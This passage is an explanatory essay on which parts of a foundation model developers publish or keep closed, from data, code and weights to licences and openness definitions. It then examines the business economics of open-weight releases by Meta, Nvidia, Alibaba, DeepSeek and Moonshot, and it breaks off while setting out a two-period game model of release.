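# Open-source versus proprietary foundation models: which components developers keep closed and why

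## The parts of a foundation model and the degrees of openness

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen. Customers reach ChatGPT's models through OpenAI's apps or through an API, an interface that sends their requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Anyone with enough hardware can download Llama and R1 and run them on their own computers.

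A foundation model consists of data, code, learned parameters and surrounding software, and nearly every developer publishes some of these parts and keeps the rest closed. Openness is therefore a matter of degree, though people tend to call downloadable models "open source" and rented ones "closed" or "proprietary". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that companies seldom publish every part because they want to keep a competitive edge.

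### From raw data to product

Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, uses a corpus that *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) describes as massive web scrapes. Only someone who has the corpus can reliably check whether test questions leaked into it, identify copyrighted or private material, or train a comparable model if they can pay for the computing.

Data-processing code makes raw web text usable by removing duplicates and junk, setting the mix of sources, and splitting the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Training code then runs the learning process with all its settings. A rival with only the code can repeat the method on a different corpus, while one with only the data must rediscover which filters and settings work through expensive trial and error.

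The architecture specifies what kinds of layers the network has, how many there are, and how they connect. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Model Openness Framework* that a developer can share the architecture alone, which lets others understand the model's structure without giving them the trained model. Someone would still have to pay to train the network before it produced anything but noise.

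Weights are the numbers that the model learns in training. Pretraining yields the base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Base weights are valuable to a firm that wants to start its own tuning from a model without the developer's chosen manner and refusals. The developer also saves intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at different moments in training and matter mostly to researchers. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, gives an example in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). Researchers working with Olmo, a model from the institute Ai2, injected new information into the training data and watched the model memorise and then forget it. They needed the full dataset and the checkpoints to do so, because the final weights alone would have shown them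 only the end state.

The next part is post-training, in which the developer trains the base model further. It uses worked examples, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's attempts. The signal may come from human raters, automatic tests (such as whether a program runs) or another model. An outsider who lacks these materials can still tune the finished model, but cannot repeat the process that made it an assistant or an agent, or inspect what the developer rewarded.

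The result is the tuned weights, which are what most people mean by "the model". Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines for the price of hardware and electricity, hire any hosting company to run it, and fine-tune it on private data without sharing that data. The owner also cannot withdraw access, which White and colleagues list among the distinctive properties of open models. A customer without the weights depends on the owner for pricing, uptime, and a model that stays the same from month to month.

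Weights need serving software to answer requests. The minimum is inference code, which loads the weights and produces output. A commercial service adds programs that share the hardware among many users, and it often filters inputs and outputs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore defines a closed model as the entire hidden procedure, which may include pre-processing, more than one language model and post-processing. A researcher who queries such a system cannot tell whether an odd answer comes from the model or from the software around it.

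Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person running downloaded weights can see every token of this reasoning. When a model is offered through an API, its owner can choose to show all of the reasoning, a summary or nothing. The full text helps customers find where an answer went wrong, but competitors could also use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

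Agent software lets a text-generating model carry out tasks. It gives the model files, tools and a memory, carries out the actions the model specifies, and feeds back the results. Someone who has the agent software can often use it with a different model, while someone who has only a model's weights has to write or find such software.

Last, using the product creates data: prompts, corrections, ratings, and records of tasks that succeeded or failed. Whoever hosts the model receives this data, so a developer that publishes weights loses access to much of it. Developers can use the data in the next round of post-training, and White and colleagues found that they mostly do not release it.

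### What counts as open-weight, and what as open source

The Open Source Initiative groups the parts of a foundation model into data, weights and code, and classifies models by which of these users can get. Users get none of them with a closed model, and only the weights with an open-weight model. With an open source AI, they also get the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built that dataset.

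*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* defines the middle category more exactly. It requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input, so a downloadable file that outsiders cannot run would not qualify.

The top category has a formal text, the Open Source AI Definition 1.0, which the OSI published in October 2024. It starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To exercise them a user needs what the Open Source Initiative calls the preferred form for making modifications, an idea it carries over from software, where that form is the source code. For a machine-learning system the definition asks for:

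- data information, detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system;
- the complete source code for processing the data, training the system and running it;
- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings.

The definition requires data information, not the full dataset. The developer must describe all the data it used, including data it cannot share, and say where to get whatever is public or for sale. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints only as an example of what a developer might include. A firm may call its weights "open source weights" only if it also provides the data information and code.

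Few models meet the Open Source AI Definition. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 met it. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not, because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have met it with a different licence.

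### Completeness and licence

That last group shows why licences matter as well as availability. White and colleagues distinguish completeness from openness. Completeness is how many of a model's components the developer has made available. Openness, in their narrower sense, is whether each component has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it.

The Model Openness Framework lists 17 components and sorts releases into three cumulative classes. Class III, the lowest, covers the architecture, the final weights and documentation, including a data card that summarises the training data without supplying it. Class II adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, along with the evaluation data. Class I adds the datasets, the preprocessing code, the intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper. According to Le Hors (2026) in *MOT*, Class III lets users build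 a product and fine-tune the model, Class II lets them understand the training process and check the developer's benchmark claims, and Class I lets them audit the model end to end and reproduce a similar one.

The OSI's definition only partly matches these classes. It requires preprocessing code, which the framework places in Class I, but not the datasets in the same class. Neither scheme was designed with products in mind, and the 17 components include no agent software or usage records.

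Under the framework, one required component with a restrictive licence disqualifies the whole release from counting as open, no matter how much else the developer publishes. The BigScience research collaboration published the weights, data and code for its BLOOM model, but under a licence that prohibits certain uses, so White and colleagues class it as "source-available" rather than open. By contrast, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 under the very permissive MIT licence but keeps the training data secret.

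A developer may license two sizes of the same model differently. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) reports that Alibaba put a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 under the standard Apache licence, but the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under terms that restrict commercial use. The weights and code of Apertus, a Swiss model, are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

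Permissive licences are now the norm among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have them, with 223 under Apache 2.0. By contrast, White and colleagues cite a count in which almost 65% of all models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence, so users could download the files but had no written permission to build on them.

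It is uncertain how legally binding any of these licences are. Open source licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author, but a training run produced the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* considers weights unlikely to qualify for copyright, though no court has settled the question. White and colleagues would prefer to release weights under licences written for data, and call the current practice an untested grey area.

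### What the well-known open releases leave out

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the OSI's requirements and found that none includes the data recipe. That requirement comes from the OSI's 2024 definition for AI. The report prints the ten points of the OSI's older software definition beside this result, but those points do not mention training data.

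The finding concerns prominent models, and complete releases do exist. Mozilla's own introduction praises the Swiss consortium for publishing weights, data and training code. The *Openness Index*, maintained by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, shows how widely models differ in openness. It awards up to six points for the availability and licence of the model and up to twelve for what the developer discloses about data and method, then rescales the total to 100. In early December 2026 Olmo 3, Apertus and K2-V2, from the Institute of Foundation Models, each had 16 of the 18 points, or 89 on the rescaled index. Their developers shared all their data and lost points only because the data's licence requires attribution. Nvidia, which shared much but not all of its data, followed with Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 83.

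OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and o3 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast were at the bottom of the index, with a score of 6 out of 100. They earned one of 18 possible points, for an API that limits which tokens the customer can see. A developer that published weights under the most permissive licence and disclosed nothing else would get six points, or a score of 33. The leading Chinese open-weight models mostly score under 50.

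Part by part, the usual pattern in 2026 is this:

| Part | Closed model | Typical open-weight release | Complete release (Olmo, Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Withheld | Withheld or loosely described | Published, or listed with its source |
| Data-processing and training code | Withheld | Mostly withheld | Published |
| Architecture and inference code | Mostly withheld | Published | Published |
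| Final weights | Withheld | Published | Published |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Withheld | Mostly withheld | Published for Olmo |
| Post-training data | Withheld | Varies | Published |
| Reasoning text | At the owner's discretion | Visible to whoever runs the model | Visible to whoever runs the model |
| Usage data | Kept by the owner | Kept by whoever hosts the model | Kept by whoever hosts the model |

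An ordinary open-weight release includes what people need to run a model but not what they need to make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes Llama as such a release, in which Meta includes the inference code but not the training code.

The evidence is least settled for post-training data. Blankvoort, writing for the European Open Source AI Index, finds that a model's fine-tuning data is often public while the data behind its base model stays proprietary. White and colleagues found the opposite for human feedback gathered from chatbots. These findings can both be true because ready-made sets of example conversations circulate freely, so a company that tunes a model on one of them has little to hide, whereas competitors can't download feedback from that company's customers elsewhere.

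Publishing weights is also a poor guide to a developer's general openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. As a group, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones in every domain, yet DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, both below the mean of 41, and companies across the field still scored poorly on training data. Closed developers withhold much more than data. Google, OpenAI and Amazon scored zero on the indicators for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture.

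### The dispute over the words "open source"

Mozilla's report has "open source AI" in its title, and a note defines "open" as having downloadable weights unless otherwise stated. Much of the industry uses the label this way. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that developers apply it to open-weight models even when the licence restricts commercial use, citing Llama and Mistral Large. Critics call this practice "openwashing".

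A presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that supports open source offices inside organisations, sets out the case for the looser usage, which is that the OSI asks too much. Open source is supposed to let people fork a work, or take it in their own direction, and developers have made thousands of derivatives of Llama with new abilities without Meta's training code or data. None of the leading commercial releases meets the OSI's definition, so the definition also risks applying to very few real models.

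Others complain that the OSI asks too little, because it accepts a description of the training data and they want the data itself. The same presentation quotes the Free Software Foundation, which would call an application nonfree if it was trained on personal medical data that could not be shared, though using it might be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy is not yet sure whether respect for users' rights requires public training sets, and expects a good answer to take at least a decade. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "fully open source AI", for releases that include the data.

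The OSI gives practical reasons for its middle position. Hospitals cannot publish patient records. Laws that permit training on a text often forbid redistributing it, and material in the public domain in one country may be copyrighted in another. The OSI argues that requiring developers to release all training data would limit open source AI to a tiny niche of systems trained only on open data. The volunteers who helped draft the definition also judged that training and data-processing code mattered more for modifying a system than the data did.

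That judgement partly supports the industry's position, because it accepts that people can modify a model without its data. But the Llama derivatives show only that weights are enough to adapt a model. Weights are not enough to study why the model behaves as it does, or to rebuild it without part of the corpus, and the Olmo experiment on memory could not have been run on Llama. Even if weights counted as source code, licence terms that forbid certain uses would still break the software definition's rule against discriminating between fields of endeavour, which long predates foundation models.

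Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* proposes judging data, code, weights and documentation separately instead of giving a single verdict on whether a model is open. This is clearly a better way to describe a release, but lawmakers need a threshold, and they have not agreed on one. Qiu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from documentation duties unless they make money, while Singapore's framework for generative AI calls for all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain the model from scratch. A free model with published weights but undisclosed training data could therefore qualify for the EU exemptions but would not meet Singapore's standard.

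## The argument that firms open what is not core to their business

A firm that publishes a model's weights gives its rivals the result of an expensive training run for free. The usual explanation for why some firms do this is that they don't make their money by selling the model. Meta sells advertising and Nvidia sells chips, so each can give a model away and keep its main source of revenue, and may even earn more as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, and they keep the weights of their best ones private.

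Most of the reasoning behind this argument dates from around 2000, when IBM, Sun and Netscape were paying programmers to write software that anyone could copy, and observers wanted to know how this benefited shareholders.

### When a release pays

The argument begins with complements, which are goods that people buy together. In *Strategy Letter V*, the software entrepreneur Spolsky (2002) gives the example of flights to Miami and hotel rooms there. When flights become cheaper, more people visit and need rooms, so the hotels can charge more. A hotel owner therefore wants flights to cost as little as possible. The lowest sustainable price is what competitors charge for indistinguishable goods, which Spolsky calls the commodity price. Spolsky concludes, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

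Publishing a program's source code or a model's weights sharply lowers its price, because anyone can then supply it and nobody can charge much beyond the cost of running it. Running a free model still requires chips, electricity and a data centre, so companies that sell these gain when more people use free models.

A firm can also lose money by releasing something that customers would have paid for. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, the economists Lerner and Tirole (2002) therefore argue that a release makes sense for a firm only if it expects to gain more profit on a complementary product than it would have made by keeping the released product proprietary. They compare the strategy to giving away razors to sell blades. In their example, Hewlett-Packard released a programming tool to help outsiders adapt the free operating system Linux to Hewlett-Packard computers, and meant to earn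 money from related consulting.

The condition fits in one line. Let R be the firm's revenue from its core product, m its profit margin on extra sales of that product, g the proportional rise in those sales that the release causes, and F the profit the model would have earned as a closed product. Release pays when

m × g × R > F

Suppose a company has a cloud business with revenue of 400 and a margin of 40%, and releasing a model would raise that revenue by 5%. The release would add 20 in revenue and 8 in profit. The company would gain 5 overall if the model would have earned 3 as a closed product, but lose 2 if it would have earned 10.

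| Core revenue | Rise in core sales | Added profit at a 40% margin | Profit forgone on the model | Does release pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| 400 | 5% | 8 | 10 | No |
| 400 | 7% | 11.2 | 10 | Yes |
| 100 | 5% | 2 | 3 | No |

The last row has the same model and percentage rise as the first, but the answer changes because the cloud business is smaller. The size of a firm's business in the neighbouring market matters as much as anything about the model.

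The condition leaves out training cost because the firm has already spent that money when it chooses whether to release the model. Training cost matters earlier, when the firm decides whether to train a model at all. If training costs 6, the company in the first row would lose 3 on a closed model and make 2 on an open one. Some open models may therefore exist only because their developers planned from the start to release them.

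The example also assumes that the company captures the extra demand, but people can run a free model on any cloud. If the company has a quarter of a cloud market worth 1,600, and the release lifts the whole market by 5%, the industry gains 32 in profit and the company gets 8 of it. Because the company would forgo 10 on the model, it would not release it, even though the release would leave the industry much better off. Lerner and Tirole expect commercial support for open source to stay limited for this reason, unless the firms that benefit form a consortium and share the cost.

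The profit forgone, F, is often small, and then even a weak complement is enough to justify release. F is small for a company that is too small to compete in the market for the released product, or that is lagging behind the leader and about to disappear from that market. Lerner and Tirole think the temptation to release is strongest for such companies.

### Why the core need not be the invention

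The core of a business is the part that earns its profit because no other firm controls it. This is often something more mundane than the firm's new technology. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, argued that when imitation is easy, the profits from an innovation may go to the owners of complementary assets rather than to the innovator.

The revised version of that article, Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with the British company EMI, which developed the CAT scanner, a machine that builds cross-sectional images of the body. EMI entered the American market in 1973. Within six years it had lost the lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business to companies that came later.

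Teece explains such cases with two ideas. The first, the appropriability regime, is how well the technology's nature and the law protect an innovation from copying. It is tight for Coca-Cola's formula and loose for the Simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that anyone can use. The second, complementary assets, are what else a firm needs to bring the innovation to market, such as manufacturing, distribution and after-sales service. Generic assets are easy to buy or rent. With specialised assets, the asset depends on the innovation or the innovation depends on the asset. Under a loose regime, a firm that controls scarce specialised assets can earn more from the innovation than its inventor.

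Unusually, the owner of a foundation model can choose whether its technology falls under a tight or loose regime of protection. Teece notes that a trade secret works only if a firm can offer its product to the public while keeping the underlying technology hidden. An API makes this possible because customers receive the model's answers without its weights. Publishing the weights moves the model to the loose regime immediately, and the firm then has to profit from something else. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, cite an argument by Azoulay and colleagues that AI firms have trouble protecting their technology in any case, which would make complementary assets more important for closed developers too.

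Firms can also misjudge which part of their business is core. IBM built its personal computer from standard parts and documented the interfaces so that other companies would make cheap add-ins. In the 1980s, Teece cited the PC as a great success for a follower with no advanced technology. But Microsoft had kept the right to sell the operating system to other computer makers, and the PC became a commodity. *How open is open enough* (West, 2003) recounts how control passed to Microsoft and Intel, and IBM then spent billions of dollars trying to get it back.

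### Opening some parts, or everything on terms

Firms release some parts of a product and keep others closed, as the earlier comparison of model releases showed. West describes the underlying tension as one between adoption and appropriability. A technology's owner needs other people to use it, which means sharing some of the benefit with them, but it also needs to keep enough to recover its costs.

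West found two compromises among computer makers. In what he calls "opening parts", a firm gives up control of layers that have become commodities and keeps full control of layers where it can still stand out. Apple did this when it granted all rights to a subset of its Mac OS X operating system. In the "partly open" approach, a firm discloses the technology under terms that make it useful to customers but hard for competitors to exploit. Sun released the entire source code of its Java programming system, but commercial redistributors had to pay royalties. Sun's chief scientist, Bill Joy, said he couldn't "just throw it all on the street" when the company was spending over a billion dollars a year on research.

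Both compromises are common in AI. DeepSeek's R1 is a case of opening parts, since its weights are free but its training data is secret. Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model is partly open because its licence is restrictive. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes (2009) describe a related business model, "mixed source", in which a software firm gives away a basic program and sells proprietary code that complements it. A developer that publishes weights and sells an agent product built on them does much the same.

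West also calls disclosure an irrevocable waiver of the firm's ability to profit from the technology. This waiver can be useful to a company that wants cheap models to spread. The company could instead sell API access below cost, but its customers would then worry about later price increases. Lerner and Tirole mention the standard argument that a firm may license its technology to several others to commit itself not to exploit the makers of complementary products later. A firm that publishes its weights makes the same commitment, more firmly than it could with any promise about prices.

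Henkel (2006), in *Selective revealing in open innovation processes*, analysed 268 survey responses about embedded Linux, the version of Linux that runs inside devices. Firms revealed about half of the code they had developed, though they had no obligation to, and protected the rest by various means. In return, they received informal help with development from other firms. *Patterns of Free Revealing*, an account of the same survey, puts the average share revealed at 49% and adds that firms protected their work while complying with the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes the software to share their changes. Henkel, Schoeberl and Alexy (2014) use the term "selective revealing" only when the innovator could have kept exclusive rights and voluntarily gave them up.

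The survey suggests that partial openness is ordinary business practice, and Henkel found that different types of firms had different reasons for it. But the survey does not establish that the half these firms protected was the core half. The comparison with models is also imperfect, because outsiders can send back corrections to code but not to weights. Jamison and Yu point out that people who build on a model contribute indirectly, through fine-tuning data, applications and patterns of use, which the owner can incorporate only into the next generation.

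### Protection against a rival's monopoly

A firm may also release a product to stop another firm from controlling the market. Netscape opened the code of its web browser in 1998, when Microsoft's browser was already free, so the release could hardly make browsers cheaper. Spolsky interprets it as an attempt to prevent a complete Microsoft monopoly in browsers, which would have let Microsoft raise the cost of using the web in another way, such as by charging more for Windows.

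Google's Android is a more successful case. After the iPhone appeared, Google had to pay Apple to be its default search engine, and Apple could raise the fee. In *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, Gee (2026) says Google responded by offering other phone makers Android for free and sharing advertising revenue with those who adopted it, a strategy Gee calls "layer defense". Gwern, in *Laws of Tech*, says the aim is to create so much competition in the neighbouring layer that no rival monopolist can emerge there.

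Suppose the cloud company from the example expects that, without a good free model, one closed developer will dominate the market and charge enough to cut the company's profit by 4. If releasing its own model prevents this, the benefit of release rises from 8 to 12, so release is the more profitable choice even if the model would have earned 10 when kept closed.

This number warrants some caution. A company that only wants a secure supply can train a model and keep it closed. Releasing the model adds protection only if customers and outside developers might otherwise settle on a rival's system. The 4 is also a guess about a monopoly that may never form, so a manager who likes open source can always find a figure large enough to justify release.

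### Advertising, chips, cloud and model access

Meta has explained its reasoning at greater length than any other firm. In its *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (1 February 2024), Mark Zuckerberg said the company's long-standing strategy was to open general infrastructure while "keeping our specific product implementations proprietary". The infrastructure included the Llama models and PyTorch, Meta's widely used software for building neural networks.

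Zuckerberg argued that outside scrutiny and development make open software safer and cheaper to run. He said that if other companies standardise on Meta's tools, Meta can more easily build their innovations into its own products. He also said that researchers like to work on widely used open systems, which helps Meta recruit. In his view, release does Meta little harm because turning a model into a product takes significant further work, other open models would be available anyway, and Meta has data and product integrations that nobody else has. Meta would still keep, among other things, the feedback from hundreds of millions of people using its AI services, which Zuckerberg considered even more important than the original training corpus.

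In the July 2024 open letter "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" as it would for closed providers (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Meta's accounts support this. In 2023 its apps brought in $133.0 billion, including $131.9 billion from advertising. A 1% rise in advertising revenue would add $1.3 billion in revenue and about $0.7 billion in profit, at the 54% operating margin the apps had in the last quarter of that year.

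It is less clear that Llama would cause any such rise. A start-up that downloads a language model does not lead people to see more advertisements on Instagram. Most of the benefits on Zuckerberg's list concern Llama as an input that Meta uses and would like to be better and cheaper, and few concern it as a complement that brings in customers. The case for release at Meta therefore rests mainly on how little it gave up. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), sceptics argued that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free model, which would make it the lagging firm that Lerner and Tirole describe.

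Nvidia fits the theory of complements much better, because every model needs chips. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research there, says the company's open-model programme is "not charity". In ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI*, he gives two reasons for releasing models. Any team that adopts an open model and builds its own AI may become a customer for computing. Nvidia also has to design chips years ahead, and Catanzaro thinks the best way to find out where AI is going is to build models and put them in front of real users. The company trained its larger models in a four-bit number format because its next generation of chips would handle that format quickly. NVIDIA's *Open Secret* says that work on the Nemotron models led to the discovery of the format, which is now influencing the design of future systems.

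The theory also explains why Nvidia releases so much. Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it has little reason to keep its training recipes secret, and it publishes them along with datasets, reinforcement learning environments and model weights. It has also set up coalitions of partners to work on models before release. These partly resemble the consortium that Lerner and Tirole had in mind, although the models Nvidia gives away still help other chip makers as well.

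In Spolsky's view, Sun made a mistake by selling hardware while promoting Java, which let the same program run on any machine and so was turning Sun's hardware into a commodity. Free models that ran equally well on every chip would do the same to Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia has so far avoided this mistake. The Decoder, a news site, observes that Nvidia optimises its open models for its own hardware, which keeps their users within its ecosystem.

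Gee goes further and treats Nvidia's models as a weapon against closed developers, because the money those developers charge for models is money not spent on chips. This is too simple, since closed developers are among the chip industry's best customers. Catanzaro himself says that Nvidia wants to support the companies that build on its products, not compete with them.

Alibaba has a cloud business, so it closely matches the worked example. If more people use Qwen, more people should rent computers to run it, and some of them will rent from Alibaba. This is an inference from what the company sells, and it is weakened by customers' freedom to run the weights on any cloud. Gee reports that Airbnb chose Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service agent, for example, but Airbnb doesn't have to run it on Alibaba's cloud. A licence that restricts commercial use could help Alibaba keep more of the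 benefit, which may be why it applied one to its largest model and not to the small one.

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the same calculation favours keeping models closed. Jamison and Yu write that closed developers earn money from API fees, subscriptions to consumer products such as ChatGPT Plus, and charges for customising a model with a client's data. Publishing the weights would let other companies offer all of these. OpenAI did release two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, which Gizmodo describes as its first in five years. The condition allows for this because F depends on the particular model. A developer can give away a model that would have earned little compared with its best one, as long as the free model does not draw many customers away from the paid ones.

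### Whether "core" means anything before the fact

An analyst can easily make this argument fit almost any decision by describing whatever a firm releases as a complement and whatever it keeps closed as core.

Spolsky's own essay uses two different core businesses to explain why Netscape's browser was given away. Netscape gave it away to sell server software, so the browser was a complement of servers. AOL Time Warner then bought the company, dropped the servers and went on paying for the browser. Spolsky explains this by saying that AOL Time Warner was an entertainment company, and that browsers are a complement of entertainment. Sun's promotion of Java does not fit his argument, and he attributes it to Sun's anger at Microsoft. He admits that his argument about Netscape is "a little bit tortured", and that a likelier explanation is that its managers did not understand the technology and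 went along with what their programmers wanted.

The remedy is to identify a firm's core business from evidence that exists before the release, starting with its accounts. A reader of Meta's 2023 figures could have predicted that a free Llama would not threaten the company's income, and could have predicted the same of Nvidia and its free models. A reader of OpenAI's price list would have expected it to keep its best weights closed. These predictions could have been wrong, but they turned out to be correct.

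West's comparison of IBM with Apple and Sun is a good test of the same kind, because all three faced the spread of Linux, which made operating systems cheap. What each firm already sold explains how it reacted. IBM earned its money from mainframes and services, so it welcomed the change. Apple and Sun sold average hardware with better than average operating systems, so a free operating system threatened what set them apart. Both released code only in part or on restrictive terms.

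This argument is less helpful for a company that sells advertising, cloud services and model access. It also cannot explain when a firm opens or closes its models. Meta grew more cautious about open releases in 2025, and in August 2026 it announced that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, as Fortune (2026) reports. Meta had its advertising business throughout, so something else must have changed, such as its view of what a closed model could earn or of what its rivals would do.

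### Developers that sell little except the model

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, are harder for this argument to explain. Neither has an advertising or chip business. Their models are their main product, yet they publish the weights of their best ones. In July 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 with a technical report, parts of the software for running the model efficiently, and tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The model was competitive, scoring close to leading Western systems on popular benchmarks.

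One explanation is that these developers sell hosting. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that Moonshot can keep selling API access and subscriptions after other companies begin to host Kimi K3. Jamison and Yu cite a model by Leisten in which releasing an AI model is profitable if complementary services, such as hosting or partnerships with large companies, are profitable enough. This explains how an open developer can survive, but not, by itself, why it should prefer to be open. Moonshot could sell the same access with closed weights, and competitors could not offer the identical product. Hosting income justifies a release only if openness attracts customers who would not have come otherwise.

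Scarce computing power helps with this difficulty. American export controls have restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. An expert interviewed by Scientific American argues that releasing weights lets a company like Moonshot spread its influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user. The shortage lowers F in the release condition. Suppose customers want 100 units of service and the developer has machines for only 30. If other hosts supply the remaining 70, the developer loses no sales it could have made. It loses revenue only to the extent that their competition lowers the price of its own 30. Scientific American points out that the restrictions do not fully explain why Chinese developers favour open weights. Nor could they explain why Nvidia or Meta do.

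Reputation is another reason to open a model. Cathay Capital's *Behind the Term Sheet* says that Moonshot opens its work to earn trust, attract talent and get independent validation that no marketing budget could buy. As an investor, Cathay Capital has an interest in presenting the decision favorably, but the point about trust is plausible. A business hesitant to rely on a young company's servers may be willing to inspect its model and run it in-house. Few such customers would have bought closed access, so the company loses little by giving them the weights.

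Moonshot's history supports a less flattering version. The Wire China (2025) reports that Kimi was originally closed, and that Moonshot began releasing its models after DeepSeek became prominent with free ones. By then Moonshot had lost momentum, and Lerner and Tirole would expect a lagging firm to open its models. They do not discuss a further effect, which is that developers could no longer charge much for a closed model once DeepSeek had published one of similar quality. Each good open release reduces the profit that the next developer would give up by opening its own model. Zuckerberg made the same point when he said that other open models would be available anyway.

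Hiring comes up in nearly every account. Lerner and Tirole explain that open work lets outsiders see what each programmer did and how hard it was, so talented programmers can build a reputation. They add that this visibility also makes it easier for competitors to hire those programmers away. For a model developer, hiring seems a better reason to publish papers and code than to publish weights, because a researcher can become well known for a method even if nobody can download the weights.

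DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls open-sourcing "more of a cultural behaviour than a business one" (quoted in translation by the University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025), but he also gives a commercial reason. He says that any moat built on closed AI will be short-lived when the technology is changing so fast. He therefore sees DeepSeek's value in its team and their accumulated know-how, and says the company loses nothing by publishing code and papers.

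The remark about know-how could save the original argument if the core of DeepSeek's business is what its staff can do next rather than the model they have just finished. Teece similarly observes that tacit knowledge is hard to transfer unless the people who have it demonstrate it to others. But nearly any research company could describe its core this way, including OpenAI, which keeps its best weights closed. A definition that broad doesn't distinguish the firms that release their weights from those that don't.

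The simpler reading is that DeepSeek and Moonshot are exceptions to the rule that firms open only what is not core. They can still meet the release condition, because a developer with few machines, little reputation abroad and competitors that offer their models for free may lose very little by publishing its main product. Both are newcomers, and West warned that findings from three established computer makers might not apply to newcomers without a platform of their own.

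DeepSeek may not have needed to satisfy the condition. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* describes a company that was fully funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, had no plans to raise money, focused on technology over commercial products, and had committed to opening all its models. A firm funded this way can publish for honour, without a commercial reason. But Gee reports that DeepSeek took its first outside capital in 2026, and Fortune (2026) calls it a $60 billion company. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* describes a talk to investors on 20 May in which Liang argued that open-source models can help businesses. Investors will want a return, so DeepSeek's future releases will be a better test of the commercial explanations than anything it published while High-Flyer fully funded it.

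## How a developer weighs present revenue against future competition

The release condition compares profits at one moment, but a release also affects how well a developer can compete later. Customers who build on the developer's model get used to it, which gives them a reason to stay. But the material the developer publishes makes it easier for them to switch to a competitor's model, because many of the same tools and methods work there.

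Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, treat the choice of how open to make a model as a two-period game. In the version dated November 2026, they find that a developer may open its model fully when it expects to lose a customer, restrict it when the customer becomes worth keeping, and open it again once the customer has enough reason to stay.

### The players and their choices

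The game has two developers, an incumbent and an entrant, and one deployer, which adapts a foundation model and offers the resulting application to users. In period 1, only the incumbent has a model. The incumbent sets a fee per unit of use and a level of openness. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model, and users decide how much to use the application. In period 2, the entrant arrives with a model of equal quality. Both developers announce their terms, and the deployer chooses one developer's model and adapts it.

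In this game, an open developer can still charge a fee for running the model. The main example is Alibaba, which publishes the weights of Qwen3-32B under the Apache 2.0 licence and charges customers to run the model on its cloud. IBM does the same with its Granite models. Xu and colleagues leave out deployers that run the weights themselves or hire another host, which is a serious omission for open-weight models because those deployers would pay the developer no fee.

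The deployer's effort, Q, also measures the quality of its application. Users choose the amount of use, α, that maximises Qα − α²/2. This gives α = Q, so use rises in proportion to quality. For each unit of use, the deployer earns θ and pays the developer a fee of w, which leaves it (θ − w)Q before the cost of adaptation.

That cost depends on the period and the model:

- Incumbent's model in period 1: cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)
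- Incumbent's model in period 2: cQ₂² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]
- Entrant's model in period 2: cQ₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + ηₑ)]

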